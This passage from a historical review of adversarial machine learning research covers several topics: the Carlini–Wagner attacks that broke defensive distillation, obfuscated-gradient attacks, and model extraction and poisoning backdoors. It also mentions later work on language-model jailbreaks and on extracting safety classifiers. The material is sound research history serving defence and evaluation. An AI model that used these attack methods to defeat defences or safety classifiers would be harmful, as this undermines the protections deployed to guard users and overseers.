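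Carlini and Wagner therefore divided the logits by $T$ before taking the gradient of the softmax, and used a slightly different rule for choosing pixels. Against a network distilled at $T=100$, their attack got 96.4% of images classified as the chosen wrong digit, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an undefended network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. They cautioned that this comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

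### An attack built on the logits

In August 2016 Carlini and Wagner followed with the full paper, which replaced the repaired saliency-map attack with three stronger ones. The basic version minimizes L2 distance:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second rewards progress toward the target class $t$:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

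This function compares the target's logit with the highest of the others. It bypasses the softmax, so large logits cannot flatten it. Carlini and Wagner had compared seven candidate functions on an undefended network. Three that used the probabilities directly often failed, while the two that used logits always succeeded.

The number $\kappa$ (kappa) sets how confident the wrong answer should be. Suppose the target's logit is 12 and the next highest is 9. With $\kappa = 0$, the attack has already succeeded, $f$ is zero, and the search concentrates on shrinking the perturbation. With $\kappa = 20$, the search keeps increasing the target's lead until it reaches 20.

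The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and the attacker searches for the smallest value that produces the chosen class. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, the attacker writes the altered image as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$ and adjusts $w$, which can take any value.

The other two attacks build on this one. For L0 distance, the attacker runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing a pixel that contributes little, until no solution remains. For L∞ distance, the attacker penalizes every change above a limit and keeps lowering the limit.

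All three attacks succeeded on 100% of the images tested, with and without distillation. The table shows the average perturbation when the researchers picked the target class at random.

| Distance | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

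Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. Their conclusion fits the MNIST results better than the CIFAR-10 results, where distillation raised the L2 and L∞ distances by about 80%. But the resulting L∞ distance of 0.023 is only about 6 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and the attack never failed.

They also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. As the Penn State group had found, the saliency-map attack succeeded less often at higher temperatures. For the new L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05, so a higher temperature gave no extra protection.

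Finally, Carlini and Wagner tested transfer by making adversarial examples for an undefended MNIST network and raising $\kappa$ until the examples also fooled a second network. Nearly all of them transferred at a $\kappa$ of about 20 when the second network was also undefended. Full transfer to a distilled network took a $\kappa$ of 40, so distillation made the attack harder but didn't stop it.

Dividing the logits by $T$ made other attacks work again, but the fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why. The method is crude for targeted attacks, and even without a defense it had worked on only 42% of MNIST digits for random targets. Distilled networks were still unsafe under L∞ distance, since the new L∞ attack broke them every time.

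Later tests by other researchers gave similar results. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only a model's final decisions and no gradients, and found that distillation did not significantly increase robustness against it. According to *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019), gradient attacks much simpler than Carlini and Wagner's can also get past the defense.

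### The Penn State replies

On July 19, 2016, shortly after Carlini and Wagner's first paper, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) released *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, a short report on a new test using the fast gradient sign method. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, the method fooled an undefended MNIST network 88.03% of the time and a network distilled at $T=100$ less than 1.5% of the time. Papernot and McDaniel did not mention Carlini and Wagner's attack or concede anything. The test filled a gap in the original evaluation, but it used another existing attack that follows the defended network's own gradient. Where that gradient is stored as zero, its sign is also zero, so the method leaves the image unchanged.

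In the second reply, *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the defense both through an undefended substitute and with Carlini and Wagner's optimization. They attributed the latter failure to gradient masking, the term from their black-box paper, and wrote that distillation had destroyed the gradients instead of reducing the model's error.

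They kept the idea of training a second network on information from the first, and dropped the high temperature. In the new version $T$ stays at 1. The defender runs the first network many times on each training image while randomly switching off some of its neurons, and measures how much the logits vary. This variation, $\sigma(x)$, stands for the network's uncertainty. The second network has an extra "outlier" class for suspicious inputs, and its training labels divide the probability between two classes:

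$$k_{\text{outlier}} = \alpha \frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad k_{\text{correct}} = 1 - k_{\text{outlier}}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.9, so an image with half the maximum uncertainty gets a label of 0.45 for the outlier class and 0.55 for the correct digit. They also added a penalty to the training loss to handle very small perturbations.

On MNIST, the new version had an accuracy of 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network. It recovered the right digit or flagged an outlier for many fast gradient and saliency-map examples when the L2 distance was below 4. Attacks like Carlini and Wagner's still succeeded for $\kappa$ between about 2 and 2.5.

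Papernot and McDaniel also attacked the network through defended and undefended substitutes and found error rates similar to those from direct attacks. This was evidence against masking, which the original paper had not tested for in this way. They called the evaluation preliminary because it covered only MNIST, and it again relied on existing attacks.

### Testing a defense against its own attacker

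Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the mistake was common. They examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness but had not proved it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for a form of gradient masking that follows from a defense's design. Of these seven, they broke six completely and one partially, within the limits that each defense's designers had set.

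One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel with a row of on-off values, so that a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient disappears. Its designers had reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from the encoding alone. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding forward but used a smooth approximation to compute gradients, and accuracy fell to 0%. For defenses that add randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random runs.

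They also listed signs that a defender can check for: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or an attack fails even when the attacker may change the image without limit. The Penn State group had seen the second sign in its own tests of distillation, when the substitute attack succeeded and the direct attack failed.

They mainly recommended adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defense is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner had similarly urged designers to find out why an attack fails before trusting the defense. A defender has to show that no attack works, because a single successful method is enough to break the defense.

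Adversarial training passed this test. The version that Athalye and colleagues examined, by Madry and colleagues, chooses the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest loss $J$ under the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In practice, the defender approximates the inner maximum with an iterative attack on each batch of training images. When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.031, or about 8 steps out of 255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47%. The attacks often succeeded, but they did not contradict the designers' claims. Athalye and colleagues noted that the method was hard to use on ImageNet and that training on L∞ perturbations gave only limited protection against perturbations bounded by other distance measures.

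Certified defenses prove that no perturbation up to a stated size changes a network's answer, whereas attacks can only establish an upper bound on its robustness. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner considered such proofs much harder to achieve in practice, and in 2017 Papernot and McDaniel still thought them infeasible for deep networks. Athalye and colleagues excluded two defenses with provable claims from their study, so its results are not evidence against certified defenses.

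### Robustness in 2026

Researchers now compare defended image classifiers mainly on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that users don't need to tune. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard for L∞ perturbations of 8/255, all published between 2018 and 2024. In a March 2026 snapshot used by *Auto-ART* (2026), one of these models classified 88.74% of unaltered images correctly and 66.10% under attack.

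That is well above the 47% from 2018 at almost the same perturbation size, though *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranked a larger network first. The model still lost more than 22 percentage points to changes of at most 3% of the pixel range, on small images with ten classes.

AutoAttack would be a much harder test for defensive distillation than the saliency-map attack was, because one of its four attacks uses no gradients. But it is a fixed set of attacks that a designer can know in advance, so a defense that passes it still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack. Part of the checking for gradient masking can be automated, and a detector in *Auto-ART* caught 11 of 12 setups already known to have the problem.

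## From shared software to the center's research agenda, 2016 to 2026

Defensive distillation had looked strong partly because its designers tested it against a particular version of the saliency-map attack. Differences between versions of an attack are easy to miss when every research group writes its own code. In October 2016 Goodfellow, Papernot and McDaniel released CleverHans, a software library with standard versions of the main attacks. They named it after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the body language of the people nearby.

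### CleverHans

*cleverhans v0.1* (2016), the library's first technical report, explains that the code was shared because results from separate implementations were hard to compare. If one group reports that its defended model keeps 80% accuracy under attack and another reports 60%, the first model may be more robust, or the first group may have written a weaker attack. The library supplied reference versions of attacks and of adversarial training so that different groups could at least run the same test.

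Researchers who used the library were supposed to report its version number, the attack, and the attack's settings, such as the value of $\epsilon$. The version matters because a correction to an attack's code can change every score measured with that attack.

Goodfellow and Papernot describe the library as their joint creation in *About*, the introduction to their blog. McDaniel co-authored the technical report, whose sixth version, in June 2018, had more than twenty authors, including Carlini, who had helped break distillation. Carlini and Wagner had also used the CleverHans code for the saliency-map attack to compare that attack with their own.

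A shared set of attacks makes scores comparable and can show that a model is vulnerable, but it cannot establish that a model is safe. A model that resists every attack in the library may still be vulnerable to others. A distilled network, for example, would have done well against the fast gradient sign method, one of the library's first attacks, and still been unsafe.

### Two calls for a research program

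After studying individual attacks, the group surveyed the field in November 2016. In *SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) complained that the work was scattered among machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation, with no common vocabulary. They wanted one threat model for the whole system around a model. In a self-driving car, for instance, an attacker could tamper with the road sign, the camera's data, the model or the command it sends to the brakes.

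The survey divided attacks into those on training and those on a finished model. It also separated attacks that corrupt a model's outputs from attacks that expose the model or its training data. It therefore covered two subjects that the group's own attack papers had not: poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data, and model extraction, in which the attacker steals the model by querying it.

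On poisoning, the survey's starting point was a theoretical limit that Michael Kearns and a co-author had published in 1993. Let $\beta$ be the fraction of the training data that an attacker can modify, and let $\epsilon$ here be the error rate that the defender will accept. No learning algorithm can guarantee that error rate unless

$$\beta \leq \frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}$$

A defender who wants 90% accuracy can therefore tolerate an attacker who controls at most about 9.1% of the data. Crude practical attacks needed more than that. Biggio's group had degraded a support vector machine by flipping about 40% of the training labels at random, or about 30% when it started with the examples the model classified most confidently.

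The model extraction attack that Papernot and colleagues described works by solving equations. A logistic regression model that returns a probability $p$ for input $x$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

where $w$ holds the model's weights and $b$ is a constant. Each query gives the attacker one linear equation. For an MNIST-sized input, 785 suitable queries are enough to solve for all 784 weights and the constant. The method did not scale to services that return only a label, which is the case that the group's own black-box attack had been built for.

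The survey ended with a theorem about the tension between accuracy and robustness when training data is limited. Its practical lesson was that an attacker can use a substitute model to get around any defense that only hides gradients.

The group's other overview, *Making machine learning robust against adversarial inputs*, came out in mid-2018, a few months before the center began. McDaniel wrote it with Goodfellow and Papernot for *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. They wanted the field to move from testing to verification, because finding ten inputs that fool a model shows only that at least ten exist. A defender needs an upper limit on how many exist, which only a proof can supply.

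The verification tools of the time could prove that a model's answer stays the same within a set distance of a particular input. They could not cover unseen inputs, and an attacker could still exceed that distance with a change that a person would consider harmless. The article left open whether attackers or defenders would eventually gain a lasting advantage, and it treated poisoning as outside its scope.

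### The 2018 award

The National Science Foundation funded the center through its Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program, or SaTC. The grant was worth $9.98 million over five years, as Penn State announced. McDaniel led a team of seven investigators at six universities:

- Penn State: Patrick McDaniel
- Stanford: Dan Boneh and Percy Liang
- UC Berkeley: Dawn Song
- UC San Diego: Kamalika Chaudhuri
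- Virginia: David Evans
- Wisconsin: Somesh Jha

Just under half of the money went to Penn State, according to Penn State's *SaTC* award record. On the research site CPS-VO, the *SaTC* record for the Virginia part of the project lists its dates as October 2018 to September 2023.

The investigators set out three research directions in the award abstract. The first was to defend trained models against adversarial inputs, with "formally grounded measurements of robustness" and a better understanding of the "limits and costs of attacks". The second was to measure and improve robustness to attacks that corrupt training data. The third was to study abuses of advanced models, including fake content from generative models and the theft of a model by someone who can query it.

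### How much of the agenda came from Penn State

The abstract cites no papers, so any link to the earlier work must be inferred from shared content and people. The inference is strongest for attacks on trained models, where "limits and costs of attacks" fairly describes three years of earlier papers by the Penn State group. Those papers measured how many pixels an attacker must change, how many queries it takes to train a substitute model, and how often the resulting adversarial examples transfer.

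"Formally grounded" fits them less well, since the group tested its defenses against known attacks and did not prove them robust. The failure of distillation and other defenses seems to have shaped the group's outlook. In *Researchers take aim at hackers trying to attack high-value AI models*, a Penn State article from shortly after the award, McDaniel's doctoral student Ryan Sheatsley said that all defenses so far had failed. The group was instead trying a honeypot, a weakness deliberately planted in a model so that exploiting it would reveal the attacker.

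Other investigators had also worked on adversarial examples. Song co-wrote the 2016 study of transfer between ImageNet models. Evans had helped develop an attack that evolved variants of malicious PDF files until one evaded the detector. Liang had worked with Jacob Steinhardt on networks with certified robustness, and that work is closer to the abstract's wording than anything from Penn State.

UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes Chaudhuri's earlier result that, for some nearest neighbor classifiers, more training data makes the system more robust. This theoretical approach to robustness also drew little on the saliency-map attack.

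Model theft resembles substitute training, since in both cases the attacker queries a model and trains a copy on its outputs. But a thief wants a copy that works as well as the original, whereas the substitutes for MetaMind's model were good enough for attacking it, though much less accurate. The equation-solving attack described in the 2016 survey is a closer precursor to model theft, and it came from another group.

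The center's work on training attacks has a different origin. The Penn State researchers had expressly excluded these attacks from the distillation paper, and in their survey they reviewed other people's work on them. Two of the center's other investigators had studied them directly. Song and co-workers showed in 2017 that about 50 poisoned training images could plant a backdoor in a face recognition model, so that it misidentified anyone wearing a chosen accessory. The same year, Liang, Steinhardt and a colleague calculated upper limits on the damage poisoning can do to models whose designers first remove outliers from the data. On a set of film reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 12% to 23%.

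The Penn State papers on adversarial examples contain no precursor to the center's work on fake content. McDaniel lists a 2019 article on "sophisbots" with Boneh, Papernot and Andrew Grotto and a 2020 policy brief on deepfakes by the same four, both after the award. The subject was in the news by 2018, and the investigators may have added it simply because it mattered.

*The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (McDaniel, Hasan and colleagues, 2022), a poster for a meeting of SaTC investigators, lists the center's five challenges. Most have a counterpart in the earlier work.

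| Challenge on the poster | Earlier Penn State counterpart |
|---|---|
| "Fragmented understanding of threat space" | The 2016 survey's complaint about scattered research |
| "Attacks cripple security-critical domains" | The group's interest in malware, from the 2015 attack paper onward |
| "Adaptive adversaries sidestep defenses" | The breaking of defensive distillation |
| "Synthetic reality threatens society" | None |
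| "Lack of strong provable guarantees" | The 2018 article's call for verification |

The match is suggestive, but the poster dates from nearly four years after the award. By then the field had learned about adaptive attacks, largely from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, so a team with no connection to distillation could have written the same line.

Co-authorship is stronger evidence because it predates the grant. McDaniel had published with Jha since 2012, at first on Android software, and Jha co-authored the saliency-map, distillation and black-box papers. Boneh co-authored the 2017 study of transferable examples and a 2018 paper on adversarial training. McDaniel's publication list has no papers with Liang, Chaudhuri, Evans or Song between 2012 and the award. So the center extended an existing collaboration with two investigators and brought in four others, who supplied much of the expertise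 on poisoning and on proofs.

### Attacks that obey the rules of their domain

One of the center's studies continues the Penn State work directly. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Beugin and colleagues (2021) asked whether adversarial examples could exist in data other than images. An attacker can change each pixel of a photograph independently, but network traffic has to follow rules. For instance, a UDP connection cannot carry TCP flags, so a system could discard any input that combined them.

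The researchers first had to find the rules. They used an algorithm by Leslie Valiant that starts with every possible constraint and deletes each one that a real observation violates. Take two yes-or-no features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. There are four possible constraints:

$$(x_1 \lor x_2),\; (x_1 \lor \neg x_2),\; (\neg x_1 \lor x_2),\; (\neg x_1 \lor \neg x_2)$$

An observation with both features false rules out the first constraint, and one with both true rules out the last. The two remaining constraints require the features to be equal. Where the researchers had a choice, they learned the most permissive set of constraints, which favors the attacker.

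They then made adversarial examples and checked them against the rules. If an example broke a rule, they used a logic solver to try to repair it by changing up to 20% of its features, or about two of the 10 or 11 in each data set.

The first data set, NSL-KDD, contained records of benign and malicious network connections and yielded 5,330 constraints. The second described 5,000 phishing websites and 5,000 legitimate ones and yielded 1,995 constraints. The time needed to learn constraints grows exponentially with the number of features, so the researchers cut the network data from 41 features to 11. This lowered the model's accuracy from 77% to 70% before any attack.

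They attacked with projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign step many times while keeping the total change within a limit. Up to 82% of the resulting examples violated the constraints (rounded to 80% on the center's poster). Enforcing the constraints restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy, with the largest gain on the phishing data.

Part of that gain comes from how Sheatsley and colleagues scored the phishing examples. The solver could not repair about 40% of them, and the researchers counted each of these as a correct classification. That is reasonable if the defender checks inputs against the rules and rejects violations, but the rules don't protect a model without such a check. The rest of the gain depends less on this assumption, since the model also correctly classified many repaired examples.

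The check would raise few false alarms. When the researchers learned the rules from the training data alone, only 1.7% of the ordinary test inputs in the network data and 0.45% of those in the phishing data broke a rule.

The researchers also combined projected gradient descent with the 2015 saliency map, changing only the most useful feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of the resulting examples broke a constraint, compared with nearly 60% for projected gradient descent alone, and the solver could repair almost all of them. The older idea of changing as few features as possible suited the kind of data the group had in mind when it proposed the attack.

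This also helps explain an apparent conflict with the group's previous study. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), which McDaniel and Papernot wrote with Sheatsley and two others, used attacks designed to obey the constraints from the start, and these caused misclassification more than 95% of the time. Even an attacker who controlled only five randomly chosen features succeeded about half the time, and the researchers concluded that constrained domains were as vulnerable as any other. The 2021 paper reached nearly the opposite conclusion, but its headline figures come from an attack that applies the constraints only at the end. Given what happened with distillation, the result from the attack designed for the constraints deserves more weight.

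The study's acknowledgments list funding from the center's grant and from the same Army agreement that had supported the group's earlier work on adversarial examples. Sheatsley and colleagues ran their attacks with CleverHans.

The center's research went well beyond this line of work, with more than 50 publications according to a summary slide from the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning. The 2022 poster includes a result on whether making linear classifiers robust to perturbations of size $r$ takes more data than making them accurate. If the classes are separated by more than $r$, the error of a robust classifier can shrink in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ training examples, as fast as for an ordinary one. This is the sort of guarantee promised in the abstract, but for a much simpler model than a deep network.

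### What remained by 2026

The investigators had promised an annual conference, and the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning said on its *Outreach & Education* page that it wanted to build a research community that would outlast the grant. In *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Papernot (2022) invited papers for the first meeting, for which he and McDaniel co-chaired the program committee. According to the IEEE notice, the meeting took place in Raleigh, North Carolina, in February 2023. By then, less than eight months of the grant remained.

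The SaTML conference has continued without the grant, and its founders no longer run it. The fourth conference met in Munich in March 2026. BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026) lists the program chairs as Konrad Rieck of BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, and Rachel Cummings of Columbia University. The IEEE call for papers covers attacks, defenses, verification, privacy, fairness and the forensic analysis of models.

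Papernot spent a year at Google Brain after his doctorate and then moved to Toronto. His interests have shifted toward privacy and ownership, as TrustAI Deep Indaba's *Keynote Announcement* (2023) shows. His group has worked on machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training data from a model. It has also worked on dataset inference, a response to model theft that tests whether someone built a suspect model from another owner's data.

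McDaniel and Jha both now work at Wisconsin, and McDaniel's website still lists him as director of the center. His papers from 2024 and 2025 include several on "jailbreaks", inputs that get a language model to ignore its safety training, and one on extracting the safety classifiers inside such models. Jha co-authored some of this work. McDaniel has also kept publishing on cloud storage and network security, as he did before 2015.

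CleverHans reached version 4 in 2021, and Papernot's Toronto group named itself after the library. But researchers have mostly moved to AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard for comparing defended image classifiers.
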